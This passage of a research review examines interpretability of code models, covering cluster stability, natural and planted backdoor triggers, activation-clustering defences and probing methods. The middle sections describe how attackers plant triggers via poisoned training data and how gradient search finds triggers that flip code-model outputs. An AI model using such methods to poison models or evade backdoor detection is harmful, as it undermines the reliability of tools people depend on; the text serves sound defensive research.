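That zero belongs to an edit called canonical identifier substitution. Two of the three fine-tuned models, those for compile errors and language identification, also score exactly 0. This would mean that all 350 clusters kept exactly the same tokens. That is hard to believe for the fine-tuned models if they were compared with the original CodeBERT, because the number of unaligned clusters rose from 22 to 44 in one and to 55 in the other. The comparison may have accidentally used the same data twice, or these rows may measure something else. Without all three zeros, the ten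 remaining edits average 0.343.

K-means can also produce different clusters from identical data, which is a more basic difficulty. Suppose six hidden states consist of one number each: 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. With K = 3 and starting centres at 0, 10 and 20, the algorithm finds the obvious pairs {0, 1}, {10, 11} and {20, 21}. With starting centres at 0, 1 and 10, it stops at {0}, {1} and {10, 11, 20, 21}, because every number is then closest to the centre of its own cluster. The best matching between the two results has similarities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, an average of 1/3. The index is therefore 0.67 for identical data.

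This also happens in practice. In *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017), almost all of 400 K-means runs on the same images of handwritten digits produced a different set of cluster sizes. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) found in experiments that choosing the starting centres more carefully makes the results more stable than choosing them at random. Running the algorithm several times and keeping the best result also helps, and Hawasly and colleagues used ten such restarts. When Yu and colleagues repeated their K-means experiments with three random seeds, their measure of the clusters' effect on confidence barely changed. Unstable membership therefore need not affect every conclusion, but it may matter more for the Cluster Sensitivity Index, which measures membership itself.

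Sharma and colleagues do not report clustering the unchanged programs again from different starting points. Doing so would give a noise floor, the value of the index from random variation alone. If all the edits used the same programs, the floor is probably not much above 0.23, the value for negating Boolean expressions, because an edit should add to the random variation. But it could be close to 0.23, and then most of the index for any other edit would be noise.

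Consistently renaming identifiers gives an index of 0.325, and two changes to their capitalisation give 0.328 and 0.334. Sharma and colleagues regard these clusters as robust to superficial changes. This is defensible, because an index of 0.325 means a similarity of 0.675, which corresponds to two clusters of 100 tokens that share about 81, so roughly four fifths of the members stay together after the names change. Some of the remaining difference may be random, and some may come from how the index counts tokens. If it compares them as strings, replacing `buf` with `q` makes {`buf`, `src`, `len`} and {`q`, `src`, `len`} only 50% similar, even if the model groups the same positions in the program as before.

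The same number can also support the opposite conclusion. A representation based purely on what the code does should not change under renaming, yet about a fifth of the average cluster changed. By the usual guidelines for clustering, this is not particularly stable. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* recommends an average similarity of at least 0.75 for a stable cluster, and describes it as highly doubtful which points belong to a cluster between 0.6 and 0.75. These guidelines are only a rough comparison, since they concern random resampling of the data and not edits to programs. But if the noise floor turned out to be low, the natural interpretation would be that CodeBERT's hidden states depend considerably on names.

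A noise floor and a comparison by position instead of by string would help considerably to decide between these interpretations, but neither would show that the model's output depends on names. The index is also an average over all clusters, so it can hide a large change in one of them. If renaming completely scattered the cluster that tracked `buf` and left the other 349 intact, the index would be 1/350, or about 0.003, and the clusters would appear almost perfectly stable.

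## Whether shortcuts learned from ordinary data form clusters

Clustering can reveal a shortcut only if the programs it affects have hidden states separate from those of other programs. Suppose a vulnerability detector relies on the name `buf`. Someone inspecting the clusters may notice this if the functions containing that name form a tight group, but not if they are scattered among functions without it. Security researchers have studied a version of this problem for years by deliberately planting associations in models and then trying to find them.

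### Planted triggers and how clustering finds them

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that contain a chosen pattern, the trigger, and labels them all with the output the attacker wants. The trained model behaves normally on most inputs but outputs that label when the trigger appears. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) used dead code as the trigger. Later attacks rename variables or functions, which is harder for programmers to notice. Neither kind of edit changes what the program does, so a model that responds to the trigger has learned a shortcut, and the researcher knows exactly which inputs it affects.

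*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for finding examples that an attacker has added to a training set. The method takes all the examples with one label, records the activations of the model's last hidden layer for each, compresses each record to 10 numbers and divides the records into two groups with K-means. K-means returns two groups even when nobody has tampered with the data, so the analyst also compares the groups' sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30. If an attacker has supplied 15% of a class, one group usually contains about 15% of the examples, and nearly all of them are the attacker's.

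A second check is the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when points lie much nearer to their own group than to the other, and close to 0 when the groups overlap. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but two of the ten scored 0.10 and 0.09. The most reliable check was to retrain the model without one of the groups and see how the new model labelled that group. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, clustering separated the planted examples from the others with nearly 100% accuracy.

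Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest that this works so well because a stop sign with the attacker's sticker still looks like a stop sign, and the network has learned to distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs. Training gives it no such reason to learn the differences within a class. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, the hidden states of the three digits were much less separated from one another than from those of the planted images.

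By this argument, clustering should miss many shortcuts that come from ordinary data, because a detector gains little by separating the vulnerable functions that contain `buf` from those that don't. But the method is based on the intuition that if a model gives two inputs the same label for different reasons, their hidden states should differ. By that intuition, clustering should separate functions flagged for a variable name from functions flagged for a missing check.

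### Searching ordinary models for triggers

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, tested whether shortcuts learned from ordinary data form clusters in code models. They looked for natural triggers, which are token sequences that shift an ordinarily trained model's output toward one label although nobody planted them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, had already found 315 natural triggers in 56 models, most of which classify images. In one model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the label on 90% of test reviews.

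The search treats the trigger as something to optimise. Let f be the model, y the target label, and x ⊕ t the program x with the candidate trigger t inserted as an identifier. The search tries to find the t that minimises the average of

L(f(x ⊕ t), y)

over a sample of programs, where L is the usual training loss. It starts from random tokens, uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would lower the loss, keeps the best one and repeats. Chen, Sun and colleagues used a tool from *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024), which reconstructs planted triggers. It considers only tokens that fit the naming rules of the programming language.

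They applied the search in 44 scenarios. Thirty-six of these combine 12 targets with three fine-tuned models: CodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5, a 2021 model that can also generate text. For two targets, the trigger should change a defect-detection verdict, one in each direction. For two more, it should raise a program's rank in code search for queries containing "file" or "data". For four summarisation targets, it should turn "open" into "close", "read" into "write", or the reverse. For the last four, in program repair, it should swap `true` with `false` or `==` with `!=`. The other eight scenarios apply the summarisation targets to two larger models, StarCoder-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, without fine-tuning.

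The following averages are for the three fine-tuned models. For search, the figure is the program's average position as a percentage of the results list, so a lower number means a stronger trigger. The other figures are the percentage of outputs that changed to the target.

| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Summarisation | 5.8% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
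| Repair | 5.8% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Search (position) | 27.2% | 28.1% | 26.5% |

The summarisation averages were 5.4% for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder. In one example, renaming the string `id` to `jupyter_eid` made StarCoder describe a function as opening a project when it closes an item.

Chen, Sun and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are prevalent, but this depends on how often a trigger must work to count. Tao and colleagues require a trigger to change the model's output for most inputs of the class under attack. In the 38 scenarios that measure changed outputs, only three triggers changed more than half. Two were UniXcoder's triggers for defect detection, and the third was one of CodeBERT's. A defence that retrains the models to ignore the triggers helps interpret the search positions. It moved the programs back to between 46.9% and 49.9%, so they probably rank near the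 middle of the list without a trigger.

Defect detection has the highest rates, but there is no comparison with random names for this task. CodeBERT classified only 61.3% of the programs correctly, so many of its verdicts may have been near the decision threshold, where almost any edit could change them. Das and colleagues found that edits that kept the flaw changed only about 2% of verdicts, which suggests that this effect is small, but they tested other detectors.

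### Where the triggered programs lie

To compare natural triggers with planted ones, Chen, Sun and colleagues also trained backdoored models. They took 1,000 programs from the defect detection data and recorded CodeBERT's hidden states at each layer, with and without triggers. They plotted the states with t-SNE, which maps points with many coordinates onto two dimensions and tends to keep neighbours together. In the backdoored model, programs with planted triggers gradually moved away from the clean ones and formed distinct clusters in the deeper layers. In the ordinary model, programs with natural triggers stayed mixed with the clean ones at every layer.

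The distances that the triggers moved the hidden states follow a similar pattern. Planted triggers moved the hidden states by an average of 0.34 at layer 1 and 1.08 at layer 7, then by 6.66 at layer 8 and 7.82 at layer 12. The average for natural triggers rose slowly from 0.97 at layer 1 to 2.82 at layer 12. However, natural triggers had the larger effect in the first seven layers. This may just be because they were longer, since early layers still closely reflect the program's text.

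These distances measure how far the hidden states shift, but how well the clean and triggered programs separate also depends on the spread within each group. Suppose each hidden state were a single number, and the clean and triggered programs followed two bell curves with centres 2.82 apart. If both curves had a standard deviation of 1, a cut-off halfway between the centres would sort 92% of the programs correctly. With a standard deviation of 5, it would sort only 61% correctly, and increasing the distance to 7.82 would raise that to only 78%. The evidence that natural triggers fail to form clusters therefore comes mainly from the t-SNE maps, which can distort or hide structure when they reduce 768 numbers to two, so a probe might still find the trigger in the hidden states.

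The planted triggers were also much stronger than the natural ones, which makes the two hard to compare. They changed nearly 100% of verdicts, while CodeBERT's natural triggers changed 18.1% in one direction and 57.2% in the other. A trigger that nearly always works has to move nearly every program across the boundary between the model's two verdicts, so it would probably cause a larger shift at the top layer whether or not somebody planted it. A fairer comparison would weaken the planted trigger until it succeeded as often as the natural one, or include only the programs whose verdicts the natural trigger changed.

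The associations differ in strength because of how they arise. In the invented dataset from the first section, 80% of the functions containing `buf` are vulnerable. For those functions, a model that uses only the name can reduce its loss from 0.693 to 0.500. A planted trigger that always occurs with the target label lets the model reduce the loss to zero. The attacker's examples also contradict what the model learns from the other data, since they may be defective programs labelled safe, and the trigger is the easiest way to fit them. A model can also fit most of the functions containing `buf` using other features, so representing the name separately reduces its loss by less.

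### Activation clustering on natural triggers

Chen, Sun and colleagues then tested activation clustering as a defence. The method clusters the training programs and removes the smaller cluster if it is below a certain size. They trained new models on the remaining data and tried the old triggers on them. In defect detection, the triggers' success rate fell from 37.7% to 23.6% on CodeBERT and from 68.1% to 28.7% on UniXcoder, but rose from 6.4% to 11.9% on CodeT5. The triggers became weaker in code search and program repair but stronger in summarisation on all three models. CodeBERT's rate in summarisation, for example, rose from 8.3% to 12.6%.

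The drop on UniXcoder is large enough to suggest that the deleted cluster contained some of the programs that supported the shortcut. But the search fitted the triggers to the old model, so they might work less well on any new one. In a separate experiment, changing seven training settings one at a time left the rate on CodeBERT at around 40%, so retraining alone probably doesn't explain the drop there, although none of those changes removed data. Deleting the same number of programs at random would show whether it mattered which programs were deleted. UniXcoder also lost nearly four points of accuracy, so the deletion may have damaged more than the shortcut.

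Some of the failures could be due to the settings, because Chen, Sun and colleagues kept each defence's original configuration. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* that the usual setting of a related method is often suboptimal for code models. That method identifies poisoned examples from the main directions in which hidden states vary. Detecting even planted triggers can require careful tuning, and an analyst looking for natural triggers has no known examples to tune on.

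The results for images are similar. Tao and colleagues found that activation clustering could not detect images with natural triggers. Another detector blends each input with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. It worked against one type of natural trigger in only three of 20 models. The researchers argue that natural triggers exploit features the model uses all the time, whereas a planted trigger adds a foreign feature.

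*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) clusters the training examples and looks for those whose label differs from the majority label in their cluster. In the invented dataset, the 40 safe functions that contain `buf` might be such examples. If the detector relied heavily on the name, it would place them among the vulnerable functions, and an analyst could then investigate why. Activation clustering doesn't make this comparison because it examines each label separately. The paper's method assumes that the hidden states have regions corresponding to spurious attributes. This may be true of strong shortcuts, but the maps of CodeBERT suggest that it isn't true of weaker ones.

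The only defence that worked consistently was retraining against known triggers, which reduced the rates in defect detection to between 1.2% and 5.7%. This method can't be used to discover shortcuts because the trigger must already be known.

### Whether the triggers come from the training data

All of this bears on shortcuts only if natural triggers reflect associations that the models learned. Chen, Sun and colleagues looked for these associations in the training data for code search and summarisation. For each token t, they computed xₜ, the proportion of its occurrences that carry the target label, and then

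z = (xₜ − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these proportions over the whole vocabulary. They called a token biased if z was above 3. All six of CodeBERT's triggers for these tasks contained at least one biased token. The trigger for "file" contained `filename`, with a z-score of 6.50, and the one for "data" contained `data`, with 17.77.

A threshold of 3 is lenient for a whole vocabulary. If the proportions followed a bell curve, about 0.135% of tokens would exceed it, or nearly 70 in a vocabulary of 50,000. The score also ignores how often a token occurs. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a test that takes this into account,

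z* = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed proportion, p₀ is the proportion expected without bias, and n is the number of occurrences. With p₀ = 0.5, a token that carries the label in 4 of 4 cases has a z* of only 2, while one that carries it in 5,500 of 10,000 has a z* of 10. The score that Chen, Sun and colleagues use would rank the first token higher, because 100% is further from the average than 55%. Gardner and colleagues also correct for testing 28,000 words at once, which raises their threshold to about 5. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for `filename`, which occurs in 9,218 functions of the dataset.

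It is less clear that the association is spurious. The biased tokens mostly repeat the target word, as in `filename` for "file", `close` for "close" and `Read` for "read". Programmers name things after what they do, so a function with `close` in its name probably does close something. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) argues more generally that neither people nor models should be expected to ignore names. In one of Chen, Sun and colleagues' examples, renaming `path` to `filename` raises a function with a hard-coded secret from sixth place to second for the query "Read credentials from file". Ranking insecure code higher is bad, but a human reader might also expect a function with a `filename` to be relevant to a query about files.

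Chen, Sun and colleagues recognise that the boundary is unclear, and they say the problem is a model's abnormally strong reliance on a feature. Judging what is abnormal requires a standard for how much the model should rely on that feature. The z-score can't provide one because it describes the data and not the model.

Their best evidence that the model uses these tokens comes from removing them. CodeBERT's five-token trigger for "file" put programs at an average position of 30.99%. Removing `filename` worsened the position to 40.86%, whereas removing tokens that were not biased generally made little difference. If the position without any trigger is about 50%, `filename` accounts for roughly half of the trigger's effect.

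But when Chen, Sun and colleagues used the five tokens with the highest z-scores as triggers, those tokens did only slightly better than five random tokens and much worse than the optimised triggers. They suggest that biased tokens have to occur in specific combinations. The search may also exploit sensitivities of the model that have little to do with the association in the data. One trigger for defect detection includes a token that never occurs in the dataset for that task, so fine-tuning cannot have linked it to the label, though pretraining might have. The strength of the triggers also varies between experiments. In a later comparison, the two success rates for defect detection on CodeBERT were 9.3% and 32.5%, well below the original 18.1% and 57.2%.

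Triggers also transfer between models. Chen, Sun and colleagues searched for triggers with two models at a time and found that they still worked, though usually less well, on a third model fine-tuned on the same data. Tao and colleagues found that most transferred triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time in image classifiers, where guessing would reach the target 10% of the time. One would expect such transfer if several models had learned the same quirks from the same data.

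However, the code triggers also transferred from models fine-tuned on Python to models of the same design fine-tuned on Java. The Python and Java data come from the same collection, and the models share their pretraining, so shared associations could still explain the transfer. The researchers also trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5's summaries and searched that model for triggers. One trigger they found turned "open" into "close" in 12% of GPT-3.5's outputs, but two others failed to transfer. Bias in the fine-tuning data probably explains part of the effect, but how much is unclear.

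### Natural triggers and adversarial perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single optimised change that can fool a model on many inputs. Chen, Sun and colleagues argue that such a perturbation exploits the model's sensitivity and needn't resemble anything in the data, whereas a natural trigger comes from features the model learned from its training data. On this view, searching for a natural trigger only uncovers an association that already exists.

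It makes sense to distinguish learned associations from arbitrary sensitivities by their causes, but the search does not separate them, because it minimises a loss and uses whichever works better. Chen, Sun and colleagues describe one of their defect detection triggers as adversarially crafted. The results for `filename` and for the five most biased tokens suggest that an optimised trigger can contain both learned associations and arbitrary sensitivities.

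Earlier work on language shows that an adversarial trigger can also reveal a bias in the data. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) searched for triggers to use as attacks, and those triggers confirmed that models exploit biases in a well-known dataset of sentence pairs. The paper notes that universal attacks often transfer across models, so transfer doesn't show that a trigger is natural.

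Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by its effects, regardless of where the trigger came from: the model is accurate on normal inputs, the same change redirects most inputs to the target, and people would still classify the changed inputs as before. That definition suits a security team, because an attacker can exploit a trigger whether it was planted or learned from ordinary data, but it doesn't suit a study of learned bias, which has to show that training created the association. The removal experiment is better evidence of that than the success rate. One could strengthen that evidence by fine-tuning a new model on data in which `filename` no longer predicts "file" and checking whether the token still has an effect.

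### What planted associations can test

Researchers often test interpretability methods on planted associations because they know the right answer. Two studies of general language models suggest that planted associations make these tests too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. The researchers subtracted the original model's hidden states from the altered model's on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. These differences alone revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An automated investigator given the differences identified specific details over 30 times better than one that could only talk to the models. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace.

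The way a model acquires a behaviour affects how easy the behaviour is to find, so strength alone does not explain why planted behaviours are easier to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models in different ways until they showed the same behaviour about equally often. An investigator then tried to identify the behaviour with help from a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The investigator succeeded 41.1% of the time with models that had learned the behaviour directly, 16.3% with models that had learned it by imitating those models' outputs, and 10.8% when the researchers had worked it into one stage of the model's original training data.

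Mixing in unrelated data was less effective here. Of eight comparisons, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two and about equally hard in four. Szablewski and colleagues used small models with about a billion parameters and harmless behaviours unrelated to code, so their percentages don't carry over to vulnerability detectors. Their best results generally required a copy of the model from before the change, but an analyst looking for a bias from ordinary training rarely has a version that lacks only that bias.

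Clustering detects planted triggers almost perfectly, but it would probably find natural shortcuts far less often. So an analyst who clusters a detector's hidden states and finds no suspicious group has learned little about whether the detector uses shortcuts. Failure on planted triggers would be more informative than success, because a method that misses a strong, artificial association is unlikely to find a weak one.

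A better test for code models would plant associations of varying strength. A researcher could select real functions so that 60%, 80% or 100% of those containing a harmless name are labelled vulnerable, without adding any mislabelled programs. They could then train a detector on each version and measure how much the name affects its predictions and whether the functions containing it form a cluster. This would show how strong a shortcut has to be before clustering can reveal it.

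## What a probe on hidden states can show

A probe may recover a shortcut from a model's hidden states even if the shortcut forms no cluster of its own. K-means gives every number in a hidden state equal weight, so a difference confined to one number hardly affects the clusters. Suppose that functions from two projects differ by 2 on average on one of CodeBERT's 768 numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each project, and that the other 767 numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The informative number then accounts for about 0.3% of the squared distance between two functions from different projects, so K-means is unlikely to separate the projects. But a rule that uses only that number, with a cut-off halfway between the two averages, picks the right project 97.7% of the time. A probe can learn such a rule from functions labelled by project.

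### Training and scoring a linear probe

The simplest kind of probe is linear. From a hidden state h, it computes a score for each possible label and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b).

Here A has one row of weights per label, b holds one constant per label, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. With two labels the formula reduces to 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), so a probe on CodeBERT has only 769 adjustable numbers (768 weights and one constant).

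The analyst runs labelled programs through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and records the hidden states at one layer. If the label describes a whole function, the analyst can average the hidden states of its tokens or use the hidden state of a special summary token. The analyst then trains the probe on part of the data, adjusting A and b to minimise the average of −log p(correct label), and scores it on the rest. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the model the property is easiest to recover.

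Probes are usually scored by accuracy, the proportion of correct answers, but accuracy depends on how common each label is. In one task from Troshin and Chirkova's *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (2022), a probe must determine whether the program declares a variable before using it. Karmakar and Robbes's *INSPECT* (2023) points out that always answering yes is right 90% of the time, so an accuracy of 91% would mean very little.

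AUROC avoids this problem. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. If a probe gives two vulnerable functions scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two safe functions 0.7 and 0.2, the vulnerable function scores higher in three of the four pairs of one vulnerable and one safe function, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe that gives every function the same score gets 0.5, however common vulnerable functions are.

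### Two ways to look for a bias

The direct way to check whether a code model encodes a suspected attribute, such as a program's author, project, language or length, is to train a probe to predict it from the model's hidden states. If a probe can predict which project a function came from using a vulnerability detector's hidden states, the detector encodes the project, though it may not use that information. Comparing probe scores before and after fine-tuning on vulnerability labels is more informative than a single score. If the project is easier to recover afterward, the fine-tuning has probably made it more prominent.

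The indirect way is to train a probe on a property that the model should represent, then check whether its predictions actually track something else. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, is the number of independent paths through a function. Long functions tend to have more paths, so a probe that detects only length can appear to detect complexity. Karmakar and Robbes noticed while designing their tasks that a probe estimating complexity on a continuous scale could score deceptively well by giving high values to long functions, so they required the exact value, from 0 to 9. Troshin and Chirkova addressed a similar problem by predicting syntax tree depth from the number of tokens alone, then measuring how much the hidden states improved on that prediction. Probes for vulnerability and correctness need such checks too.

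If a complexity probe relies on length, that is first of all a flaw in the probe, which the analyst trained. The model itself may estimate complexity in another way or not at all.

Like an output test, a probe finds only what someone thought to label. Clustering hidden states can suggest properties to label.

### What early probes found in code models

When Karmakar and Robbes began their work, the only earlier probe of a code model they knew of tested for programming language, an attribute that could well be unwanted. But most research since then has probed for properties that a code model ought to represent. In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) trained linear probes for four properties, with 10,000 examples each. The table gives the best-known models' accuracy in percent. BERT was trained on English text, while GraphCodeBERT's training data also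 included information about how values flow between variables.

| Property | Guessing | BERT | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in five ranges | 20.00 | 76.05 | 68.15 | 71.10 |
| Syntax-tree label of a token | 5.00 | 89.90 | 89.45 | 85.50 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10.00 | 42.65 | 41.40 | 46.70 |
| Misspelled data type | 50.00 | 86.85 | 93.85 | 97.20 |

BERT beat CodeBERT on every task except detecting misspelled types. Karmakar and Robbes doubted that BERT knew much about code and thought it more likely that the code models had learned less than expected. In either case, an accuracy of 90% on grammatical labels can't be evidence that training on code taught the model grammar.

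Troshin and Chirkova extended this work to eight tasks, including variable scope and data flow, and gave each a simple baseline. The hidden states beat the baseline on every task, but only slightly when the probe had to judge readability or distinguish correct solutions to a programming problem from incorrect ones. On the other six tasks, BERT did worse than the code models. Masking punctuation hurt the code models' results on almost every task, while renaming identifiers had little effect except when the task was to predict a name. So an analysis that discards common punctuation before clustering, as Sharma and colleagues' did, may miss much of what these models encode about a program's structure.

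*AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) tried to recover whole syntax trees and scored each one by how many of its parts matched the real tree (F1). For Python, GraphCodeBERT reached 0.75, and a copy of CodeBERT with random weights above its token vectors reached 0.37. This gap is better evidence of learning, because the randomised copy received the same programs. But RoBERTa, trained only on English text, reached 0.68, about four fifths of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.75. All the models encoded the tree best in their middle layers, and the probe needed only 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions.

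Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, objected to a common assumption in probing studies, that tokens close together in the syntax tree should have similar hidden states. In one of their examples, a variable `a` in a condition is two steps from its neighbour `b` in the tree and four steps from another `a` in the return statement. In CodeBERT, however, the hidden states of the two `a` tokens are 65.78 apart, while those of `a` and `b` are 85.45 apart. This is only one example, but it suggests that a name can be more prominent than grammar in a hidden state.

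Ma and colleagues trained probes to predict relations directly, such as whether two pieces of code belong to the same small part of the syntax tree or whether one statement depends on another. Syntax was easier to recover than control flow or dependence. A later version of the study added much larger models, such as StarCoder and CodeLlama, which had no great advantage.

### Tokens that determine their own labels

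A probe can easily reach high accuracy on grammatical labels in code because many tokens have only one grammatical role, which is also why clusters of code tokens align so easily with grammar. In Java, `while` is always a loop keyword, so a probe can label it correctly by recalling its label from training, without any information about the surrounding program. In *Exploring Software Naturalness through Neural Language Models* (2020), even the baseline model easily labeled the tokens of C programs by kind, such as keyword. Tokens with only one role probably account for much of BERT's 89.90% accuracy.

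Later studies made memorising less useful. For *INSPECT*, Karmakar and Robbes dropped the syntax-label task and tested probes on keywords that were not in the probes' training data. A probe might learn the category of primitive types from `int` and `double`, then have to recognise `float` and `short`. Ma and colleagues used labels that depend on context. Their scheme labels parentheses around a condition differently from parentheses around the arguments of a call, so a probe can't determine the label from the token alone.

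### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. A control task gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. In code, `while` might be labelled "string literal" in every program. Knowing grammar doesn't help with such labels, so the probe has to recognise each token and memorise its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

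Suppose a probe with an extra layer labels 97% of tokens correctly and gets 92% on random labels, while a linear probe gets 95% and 70%. The larger probe is more accurate, but its selectivity, the difference between its two scores, is only 5 points, so its 97% could come largely from memorising. The linear probe's selectivity is 25 points. Since it is much worse at memorising and still gets 95%, more of its accuracy probably reflects how the hidden states represent grammar.

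Hewitt and Liang got similar results when they predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early model of English. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Shrinking that layer to 10 units reduced control accuracy to 80.6% but barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

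Selectivity can also show a difference between networks that accuracy does not. A linear probe had nearly the same accuracy on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on an untrained network (96.3%), but its selectivity was 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words.

The same idea applies to attributes of whole programs. Suppose an analyst labels 20 projects careless and 20 careful, then trains a probe on some functions from these projects and tests it on others. The probe could succeed by identifying each project and matching it to its label, even if the model does not represent carelessness. As a control, the analyst could divide the same 40 projects into two random groups and train a probe to predict the group. If it does almost as well, the model probably encodes the project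 rather than the quality of its code.

### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a hidden state R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view one should always use the best probe available, whatever its size, and there is no real difference between a probe learning the task and the hidden states encoding it. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorising, since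 knowing a language involves a good deal of it.

Their argument also implies that if no two inputs produce the same hidden states, the hidden states contain exactly as much information about any property as the source text does, since one could in principle reconstruct the text from them. A model would then encode a function's project whenever the project can be determined from the text, and one would not need to train a probe to find out.

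Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may make some information easier to extract, but they don't offer a measure of this. Ease of extraction is what matters for a study of bias, because a model's later layers can use an attribute more readily if a simple rule recovers it. If a very large probe reconstructs the author's identity, that is therefore weak evidence of a likely shortcut. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes even if Pimentel and colleagues are right about information.

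They also suggest a useful comparison, which measures how much information the hidden states add beyond the word alone. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's hidden states reduced it to 0.23 bits, and word vectors that ignore context reduced it to 0.39, so context contributed only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, the largest contribution from context in any of the 11 languages was about 12%. In code, this comparison would give a probe no credit for labelling `while` but some credit for distinguishing two kinds of parentheses.

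Control accuracy is also hard to interpret because it depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes selectivity as isolating the contribution of knowledge encoded in the model, which assumes that the control task measures only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) by replacing GPT-2's weights with random ones. The same linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.75% to 35.76%, and a larger probe's fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023), control accuracy in one test fell from 75.8% to 60.8% between the lowest and highest layers of a single model.

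A layer can score higher on selectivity just because its hidden states preserve less about which token they came from, so selectivity doesn't measure grammar alone. This doesn't invalidate Hewitt and Liang's method, because their comparison of layers already relied on this effect.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan also found that different controls can rank methods differently. One method they tried has no separate probe; GPT-2 itself produces the label after a specially trained prefix. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.80 points, but it learned the least on its own when tested on the randomised network. It reached only 13.14% there, barely more than always choosing the most common label, while the two ordinary probes reached 38.84% and 47.89%.

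### Counting the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. One version of the method sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on those labels and use them to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

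L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | hᵢ₊₁),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and yᵢ₊₁ and hᵢ₊₁ are the labels and hidden states in the next one.

For example, 1,000 functions might each have one of two possible labels, sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits. If a probe trained on those 100 functions gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels take 0.152 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. If the probe still gives each label a probability of 0.5 after training on 100 functions, and reaches 0.9 only after training on 500, the total is 100 + 400 + 76 = 576 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the property in the first case is much easier to learn from the hidden states.

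Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's lowest level, where the vectors don't depend on context, a probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, while description length was shorter for the real ones in all ten. Description length also distinguished trained models from randomised ones more clearly than accuracy did.

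Description length is therefore a better basis than accuracy for comparing how readily two models encode an author or project. It may help less with grammatical labels in code. Java has only a few dozen keywords, and a probe could probably memorise their labels from a small first block of training data. The description would then be short even if the hidden states encoded only the identity of each token, so the labels would still need to depend on context.

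### Shortcuts learned by the probe

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a spurious association from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspected that it was combining two clues, that a word looks plural and that it is a name, in a way the linear probe could not.

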